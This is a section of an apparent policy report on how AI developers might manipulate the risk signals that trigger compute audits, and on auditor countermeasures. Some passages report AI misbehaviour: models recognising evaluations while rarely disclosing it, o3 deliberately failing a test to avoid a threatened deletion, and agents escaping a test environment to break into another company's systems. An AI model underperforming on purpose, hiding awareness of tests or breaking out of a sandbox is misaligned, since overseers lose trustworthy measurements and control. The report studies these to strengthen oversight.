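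## How developers can manipulate risk signals, and what auditors can do

The calculations in the previous section don't account for developers reacting to the signals an authority uses. But a developer that knows what triggers an audit may try to look less suspicious, and one with hidden compute has the most to gain from doing so. There is good evidence that developers influence benchmark scores and negotiate what outsiders can see, but very little that any of them does so to hide training compute.

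### What counts as gaming

Gaming means changing a risk signal without changing the conduct that the signal is meant to reveal. Suppose an auditor finds that a developer's model has a capability residual of 12 points, which suggests about ten times the declared compute. A year later, the developer's next model has a residual of zero. There are at least four possible explanations:

- **Error.** Someone set up the second test wrongly, so the model scored too low.
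- **Real improvement.** The developer now declares the compute it used to leave out.
- **Lawful avoidance.** The developer trained a smaller model to stay below the threshold, and declared it correctly.
- **Gaming.** The developer still leaves out most of its compute, but gave the auditor a weakened version of the model.

A full compute audit would distinguish most of these. It would find no missing compute after a real improvement or lawful avoidance, but it would find as much as before after gaming. To tell gaming from error, which can produce the same low score, the auditor needs evidence of what the developer's staff knew.

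Lawful avoidance can still defeat the purpose of a rule. Casper and colleagues warn that loose accounting guidelines would encourage "creative compliance". For example, a company might publish its synthetic data only because public data don't count towards the EU threshold. The company would then have no undisclosed compute, so only a change in the rules could close the loophole.

### Why a known rule changes what it measures

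*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models this problem as a game. Its opening example is a school that selects pupils. Children from homes with many books tend to do better at school, so the number of books is a useful predictor. But parents who know that the school counts books can fill an attic with books they never read.

In the game, a player called Jury publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people. A second player, Contestant, sees the rule and can change the facts that Jury will look at, but changing them reduces his payoff. Acceptance is worth 1 to Contestant and rejection −1, so he makes a change if it gets him accepted and the reduction is less than 2. Jury wants its decisions to be right about Contestant as he was before the change.

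For a developer, acceptance means not being flagged. In the previous section's example, hiding compute was worth €50 million, the fine was €300 million, and an audit found hidden compute half the time. An audit costs an offender €175 million on average, so the offender would pay almost that much to avoid one. An honest developer would save only €1 million in staff time. So gaming will probably reduce a signal's sensitivity more than it reduces false positives.

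Suppose it halves the sensitivity of the 80% signal to 40% and leaves the false positive rate at 10%. Among the 40 developers, the signal then flags an average of 0.8 of the two offenders and 3.8 of the 38 honest developers. The share of flagged developers that are offenders falls from 30% to about 17%. With five audits, the authority's chance of finding at least one offender falls from 91% to about 62%.

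Gaming also weakens deterrence by reducing each offender's chance of getting caught from 35% to about 19%. That is still above the 14.3% needed to make honesty the better choice in this example. If gaming reduced sensitivity to 20%, the chance would be about 10%, and hiding compute would again be the better choice.

The authority might not notice. If honest developers also learned to avoid the signal, and the false positive rate fell to 5%, about 30% of flagged developers would again be offenders. The authority would see the same success rate as before while missing most offenders, and could discover this only by auditing unflagged developers.

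Jury, the player that sets the rule, can allow for gaming in advance. Suppose good pupils come from homes with at least 100 books, and no parent will buy more than 50 to get a child in. The school can then require 150. Similarly, if developers would lower their residuals by at most 4 points to avoid an audit, the auditor could flag residuals above 2 points instead of 6. But an honest developer with a residual of 5 would then have to accept an audit or start gaming too.

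Hardt and colleagues prove that Jury can get close to the best achievable accuracy when the cost of a change has a simple form, as with the price of books. When costs can take any form, even approximating the best rule is computationally intractable. Jury must also know the costs. *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (2017) studies a rule-setter that doesn't know them and has to learn from people's reactions over many rounds. An authority with 40 developers and five audits a year would have very few reactions to learn from.

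### Weak or selective benchmark testing

Selective testing is the best-documented way to distort a signal. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. Using data on 2 million comparisons, they found that a few developers could test many versions of a model in private and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions in the run-up to releasing Llama 4. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on the same site, as they acknowledge.

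Developers game test scores to raise them, whereas a developer hiding compute would want a lower score. The documented practice therefore tends to create false positives, making developers look as if they used more compute than they declared. Suppose a developer tests 27 versions of a model, and their scores vary independently with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The best score will be about 3 points above the average. If a tenfold increase in compute adds 12 points, publishing only that score makes the developer appear to have used about 1.8 times the compute it declared. Training for the test can have a larger effect. In a controlled experiment, Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, and its win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%.

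A developer could submit a deliberately weak version of a model to a leaderboard to hide compute, though it is conjecture that any do. Singh and colleagues found no guarantee that the version on the leaderboard was the one the developer offered to the public. An auditor can instead buy access through an ordinary customer account, test the model on sale, and repeat the test after updates. Singh and colleagues recommend that the leaderboard publish every result permanently and limit each developer to perhaps three private versions at a time.

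An auditor that can't find out how many versions of a model a developer tried can estimate how many it would take to explain the result. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) calculates this for one model's lead over another. The answer is a curve rather than a single number because it depends on how similar the hidden versions are. Near-identical versions give a developer few separate chances at a lucky score. In one of the paper's settings, 27 related versions require the same safety margin as 5 to 19 independent ones. A lead might survive up to 17 hidden versions, for example, if the scores of every pair have a correlation of at least 0.56.

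Yang and Chen also checked 394 claims that one model on the Open LLM Leaderboard is better than the model ranked just below it. In 391 cases the lead was too small to be statistically convincing even if the developer had tested only one version. An auditor therefore shouldn't choose between two developers because of a small difference in rank. The same calculation should work in reverse for a developer that submits the worst of several versions, though Yang and Chen don't test that. The auditor would still have to make an assumption about how similar the versions were, since outsiders never see the rejected ones.

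### Sandbagging by a developer

Sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming on an evaluation, would lose sales for a developer that markets its model on high scores, because customers who compare scores would buy from someone else. Based on estimates by Ho and colleagues, hiding nine-tenths of a model's compute would mean giving up as much capability as the frontier gains in about eight months. A developer could show customers its real scores and give auditors lower ones, but an auditor who bought the product would see the difference.

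This restraint disappears if the model has no outside customers. It is weak if customers judge a model on their own work and ignore public scores, or if avoiding the legal duties is worth more than the lost sales. It also fails when a test measures something customers don't pay for, such as knowledge of biological weapons, where a low score loses no sales and may reassure regulators. An auditor looking for undisclosed compute should prefer to test skills with commercial value, such as programming, because hiding them loses the developer money.

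### When the model reacts to the test

A model can also underperform without its developer wanting it to, if it recognises that it is being tested. This recognition is called evaluation awareness. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor. Opus 4.6 disclosed that awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%.

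A model can recognise a test without sandbagging, but O'Brien describes a case where both happened. Researchers gave OpenAI's o3 a chemistry test with a hidden note saying that high-scoring models would be deleted. The model worked out the right answers and then submitted a failing score, although nobody had told it to preserve itself. The researchers had built the test to provoke this behaviour, so the result doesn't show how often models sandbag on ordinary questions.

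If a model sandbagged on an auditor's benchmark, its residual would be too low, and its developer might be misled along with the auditor. A gap between test scores and everyday performance is therefore not proof that the developer cheated. O'Brien recommends keeping models' written reasoning readable and giving independent evaluators more access, including to models' internal workings. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), by the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic, found that extra training restored full performance in models built to underperform, while changing the prompt did so unreliably. Outsiders usually can't retrain a closed model, so retraining is more useful in an audit than in screening.

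### Favourable accounting

A developer can also lower its declared compute by choosing the narrowest defensible reading of the counting rules. Casper and colleagues argue that the exclusions in the Frontier Model Forum's guidance, such as discarded branches of training, would let developers leave out substantial parts of their work. The Forum represents large developers, so the companies that report their compute have helped shape the guidance on how to count it. This is evidence that they have an interest in lenient rules, but it doesn't show that any member has under-reported to an authority.

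An auditor can ask for an itemised compute report and also check it against the developer's spending. As Casper and colleagues point out, a developer that buys data generated by another company's closed model may not know how much compute went into it, but the cost is easy to audit. If the report covers €2 million of purchased data and the developer's ledger shows €10 million, the auditor can ask about the other €8 million.

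The auditor can also look at all the declarations together. Suppose 12 developers declare totals between 5 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP. If the totals were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, about two would be above 9 × 10^24. Seven above that level would be very unlikely by chance. But some of the seven may have stopped training early to stay below the threshold, which is lawful.

*When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (He, 2026) simulates 80 firms that learn by trial and error and copy profitable rivals, to try to separate real behaviour near a legal limit from what a regulator observes. Replacing an ambiguous rule with a clear one that a computer could apply raised the share of firms operating just inside the limit from 36.7% to 41.1%, while the share that appeared to be there rose from 28.1% to 40.3%. Most of the apparent increase therefore came from more precise measurement.

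He then tried a design that randomised part of the audit rule and also checked for harmful outcomes, without increasing the expected number of audits. The share of firms just inside the limit fell to 38.0%, and harm to consumers fell by about 12%. In a smaller comparison, raising the audit rate by a third without those features left the share at 40.8%. He invented the firms' costs and harms, so these figures illustrate how gaming could arise but don't predict its size. For training compute, the closest equivalent to an outcome check would be testing the capabilities of models declared just below the threshold, regardless of their paperwork.

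### Partial disclosure

A developer can tell the truth and still mislead an auditor by choosing which records to show. A recent investigation at OpenAI shows how much the terms of access can matter, although it didn't concern training compute. OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) report in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that the only outside investigation consisted of three researchers working for six days at OpenAI's offices. They could examine seven questions agreed in advance and couldn't query the main model involved. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. This doesn't prove that OpenAI hid anything, and it may have had good reasons to protect its secrets.

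Goyal and colleagues also tested what helps an auditor spot manipulated evidence. They trained 1,500 small models and simulated a developer that sometimes answered a query with the model's response to a different input. An automated auditor had to tell the real responses from the substitutes. Access to the model's internal calculations helped more than extra queries or a larger auditing program. In a separate task, measuring bias between two groups, extra queries or a larger program helped more than access. Although the models were small and the developer was simulated, the first result suggests that more of the same evidence may not make up for a lack of access to its source.

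For training compute, the source is the original job log, not the developer's summary. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that neither the EU's AI Act nor the former US reporting rules established an independent technical way to check that reported compute is accurate or that developers have disclosed all relevant runs. An auditor therefore depends on records. Random checks of a job log, as described in the previous section, have a good chance of exposing a hidden run only if the auditor picks the entries, because a developer that picks them can leave the run out. The auditor should first get a complete index of jobs, then choose from it without warning and record every item the developer withholds and why.

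### Delayed and internal-only release

A developer can make a model look less suspicious by delaying its release, because the capability residual compares the model with others released at the same time. Suppose the compute needed for a given capability falls to a sixth of its previous level each year. A model released six months after training ends will then appear to have used about 40% as much compute as if it had been released immediately. If it would have appeared to use ten times its declared compute, it will now appear to use about four times.

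Nobody has shown that developers delay releases for this reason, and it would cost them six months of sales. Safety testing is a much more ordinary explanation for a delay. The auditor can avoid the problem by asking when training ended, with saved copies of the model as evidence of the date, and using that date in the calculation.

Keeping a model for internal use removes the benchmark signal, and it may be lawful for the reasons given earlier. The auditor can still ask developers for a list of every large training run, including unreleased ones, and for dated documents about what each model was for. Without those documents, a developer could later claim that it never planned a release.

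### Computing capacity held through other firms

Most leading developers rent chips, so an auditor can't treat a contract with another company as a warning sign. A developer could spread its work across suppliers or affiliates so that none of them sees the total, though this too is conjecture. The methods for detecting structuring described earlier would help if cloud providers shared their records, but most aren't required to.

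Casper and colleagues propose treating formal partners as one developer, which would cover companies that pass a partly trained open model between them under a contract. Informal ties are harder to prove, and an auditor would have to look for shared staff or unexplained payments.

The auditor can also compare the developer's records with its suppliers'. Suppose a developer lists 12 million H100 hours from three suppliers, but the suppliers' statements add up to 15 million. At 40% utilisation, the missing 3 million hours would be enough for about 4.3 × 10^24 FLOP, more than two-fifths of the EU threshold. Some of the difference might be time that the developer reserved and never used. This check works only for suppliers the auditor knows about, so the auditor should identify them from the developer's payments rather than its own list.

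### Two simulations of strategic auditees

Two studies from 2026 model how companies might respond to repeated or imperfect audits. Neither studies real compute audits.

*A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) simulates a firm that reports a figure to an auditor in each of 12 rounds. The benchmark pairs five kinds of misleading report with five audit policies and runs each pair 30 times. The auditor raises an alarm if the reported figure differs from the true one by more than random variation would explain. That margin is about 3 percentage points for a sample of 1,000 people and almost 10 for a sample of 100, so the firm can hide a 5-point overstatement by reporting on a smaller sample.

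| What the firm does | How the auditor responds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Always overstates by 5 points | Audits every third round | Caught at the first audit |
| Overstates only in rounds without an audit | Audits four random rounds, but publishes the dates | Never caught |
| Guesses the dates and overstates in the other rounds | Audits four random rounds and keeps the dates private | Caught in all 30 runs |
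| Overstates by 5 points, using a tenth of the usual sample | Audits every third round | Never caught |
| Overstates by 5 points, using a tenth of the usual sample | Same dates, with a minimum sample size | Caught at the first audit |

The minimum sample size would also flag an honest firm with a small population. Under another policy, the auditor checks every later round after finding a suspicious gap. Against constant overstatement, this policy left half as much misreporting in unaudited rounds as auditing every third round did. It didn't help against a firm that knew the initial audit dates and reported honestly on them, because the auditor never saw a gap. Ordinary sampling noise in honest reports triggered false alarms in about 5% of audits. A correction limited these false alarms but delayed detection of one kind of gaming from round 2.7 to round 4.2 on average.

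Burnat and Davidson chose their numbers partly to trigger the behaviour they wanted to study. The firm doesn't learn, and neither side has costs or rewards, so the benchmark can't show which strategy a real company would choose or how common each strategy is. It also gives the auditor the true figure in every audited round, which a compute auditor lacks. But its audits can't examine earlier rounds, whereas a compute auditor who arrives in June can ask for the logs from March. Behaving well on the day of the visit would therefore help a developer less than it does in the benchmark.

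The second study is Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Differentially Private Auditing Under Strategic Response*. Here the auditor sees statistics about several kinds of harm, with random noise added to protect the people in the data. It has to divide a limited amount of accuracy and follow-up work among them. The developer sees this plan and puts most effort into reducing the harms that the auditor observes best. The study measures the outcome with an "observability gap", added up over all the harms:

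Gap = sum of importance × (1 − observability) × remaining harm

In one example there are three equally large harms, and the first is three times as important as each of the others. If the auditor treats them alike, the gap is 3.31. If it gives the first harm 60% of the follow-up work and 80% of the accuracy, the gap falls 17%, to 2.74. The developer then reduces the first harm further and lets the other two grow.

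The study's main proposal is an algorithm that accounts for the developer's reaction when dividing the auditor's resources. Compared with an even split, it reduced the gap by 5–14% when all harms were equally important and by 20–44% when they weren't. When harms differed in importance, it also did 13–20% better than a simple split by importance. Under the strictest privacy limit, all the plans performed about equally well. The model covers a single round and assumes that the developer knows the plan and responds perfectly. Burnat and Davidson say that no one has tested whether real developers behave this way.

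The percentages don't apply to training compute, where privacy noise isn't the main obstacle, but the mechanism may. If auditors check chip hours carefully and barely look at synthetic data, developers will take more care with chip hours, and mistakes and omissions will be concentrated in the synthetic data.

### Should an authority publish its selection rule?

A published rule lets developers predict what will lead to an audit and keep suitable records. It also makes it harder for officials to favour a national champion or punish a critic, and helps courts judge whether the authority treated similar companies alike. An unusually efficient developer could point out in advance that the rule will flag it every year, and offer evidence to explain why.

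The case against publication is that an offender would gain far more from the same information than an honest developer would, judging by the €175 million and €1 million figures. If it had the exact cut-off, an offender would know how much it had to change and could avoid paying for further changes.

Keeping the rule secret is "not a robust solution", as Hardt and colleagues put it, because rules leak and people can work them out from past decisions. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company whose secret formula volunteers tried to reconstruct by pooling their data.

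Ghalme and colleagues measure the effect of secrecy with the "price of opacity":

Price of opacity = error rate when people must guess the rule − error rate when they know it

Keeping a rule secret can make decisions much less accurate, even if people's guesses about the rule are nearly right. People who game a rule move just far enough to pass it, so many end up close to where they think the boundary is. A small mistake about the boundary then puts all of them on the wrong side, including some who deserved to pass and would have passed under a published rule. In an experiment with loan data, secrecy did the most harm to applicants with few social connections, who had fewer examples to learn from. Among AI developers, a start-up might have the same disadvantage, while a large company could hire former regulators. Secrecy can also make decisions more accurate in some cases.

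*Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) studies people who don't know the current rule and respond to an average of past ones. In the worst case, when people have long memories, hiding the rule can multiply the rule-setter's mistakes by as much as 1 / (1 − γ), where γ is the weight people keep on each older rule. A γ of 0.9 gives a factor of ten. Part of the reason is that people who know they can't pass have no reason to change their information, so it stays accurate, but they may change it if they have to guess the rule.

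These studies undermine the assumption that secrecy must help the auditor, but they don't settle whether it helps in compute audits. They concern rules designed to withstand gaming, and an authority with untested signals doesn't have such a rule. Ghalme and colleagues also assume that people can learn from a sample of past decisions, but developers could learn little from five audits a year.

### Publishing part of the rule

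An authority could publish its criteria but keep their weights secret. Developers would know that it looks at capability residuals, inconsistent figures and unanswered requests, but not how many points each is worth. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) studies a similar compromise, in which the rule-setter gives everyone the same partial information. Equal treatment is important because privately briefing a few large developers would be unfair to the others and would make it easier for those few to game the criteria. A judge or an independent reviewer should be able to see the weights in confidence. Otherwise, nobody outside the authority could tell whether it had applied them consistently or changed them to single out a particular company.

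Rotating the tests would make it harder for developers to prepare for any one of them. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (2021) shows that the outcome depends on how quickly each side adapts. An auditor can write new questions faster than a developer can train a new model. This gives the auditor an advantage over a developer that trains for the test, but not over one that submits a different version of its model.

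Developers have the least influence over audits chosen at random, because changing a signal doesn't affect the draw. The authority can publish what share of its audits are random, but the benchmark's results suggest it should keep the names and dates private until it starts work. On a small budget, random audits would deter few offenders on their own, since one a year among about 35 unflagged developers gives each a 3% chance of being picked. They are more useful for finding out whether the signals have stopped working.

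The authority can also give more weight to signals that are hard to fake. Hardt and colleagues tested their method on spam from a Brazilian social network. A spammer could easily change some features of a message, but removing the link to harmful software would have defeated the message's purpose. Similarly, a developer can easily reword a declaration or choose which version of a model to submit, but it can't train a large model without running the chips, and it would need a cloud provider's help to falsify that provider's records.

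Signals that are hard to fake aren't always informative, as electricity use shows. The authority won't know how much each developer would have to spend to change a signal, and an amount that deters a start-up may be trivial for a company with €10 billion in revenue. Combining signals makes gaming harder, because an offender that falsifies its chip records may not know that an engineer has already described the training run.
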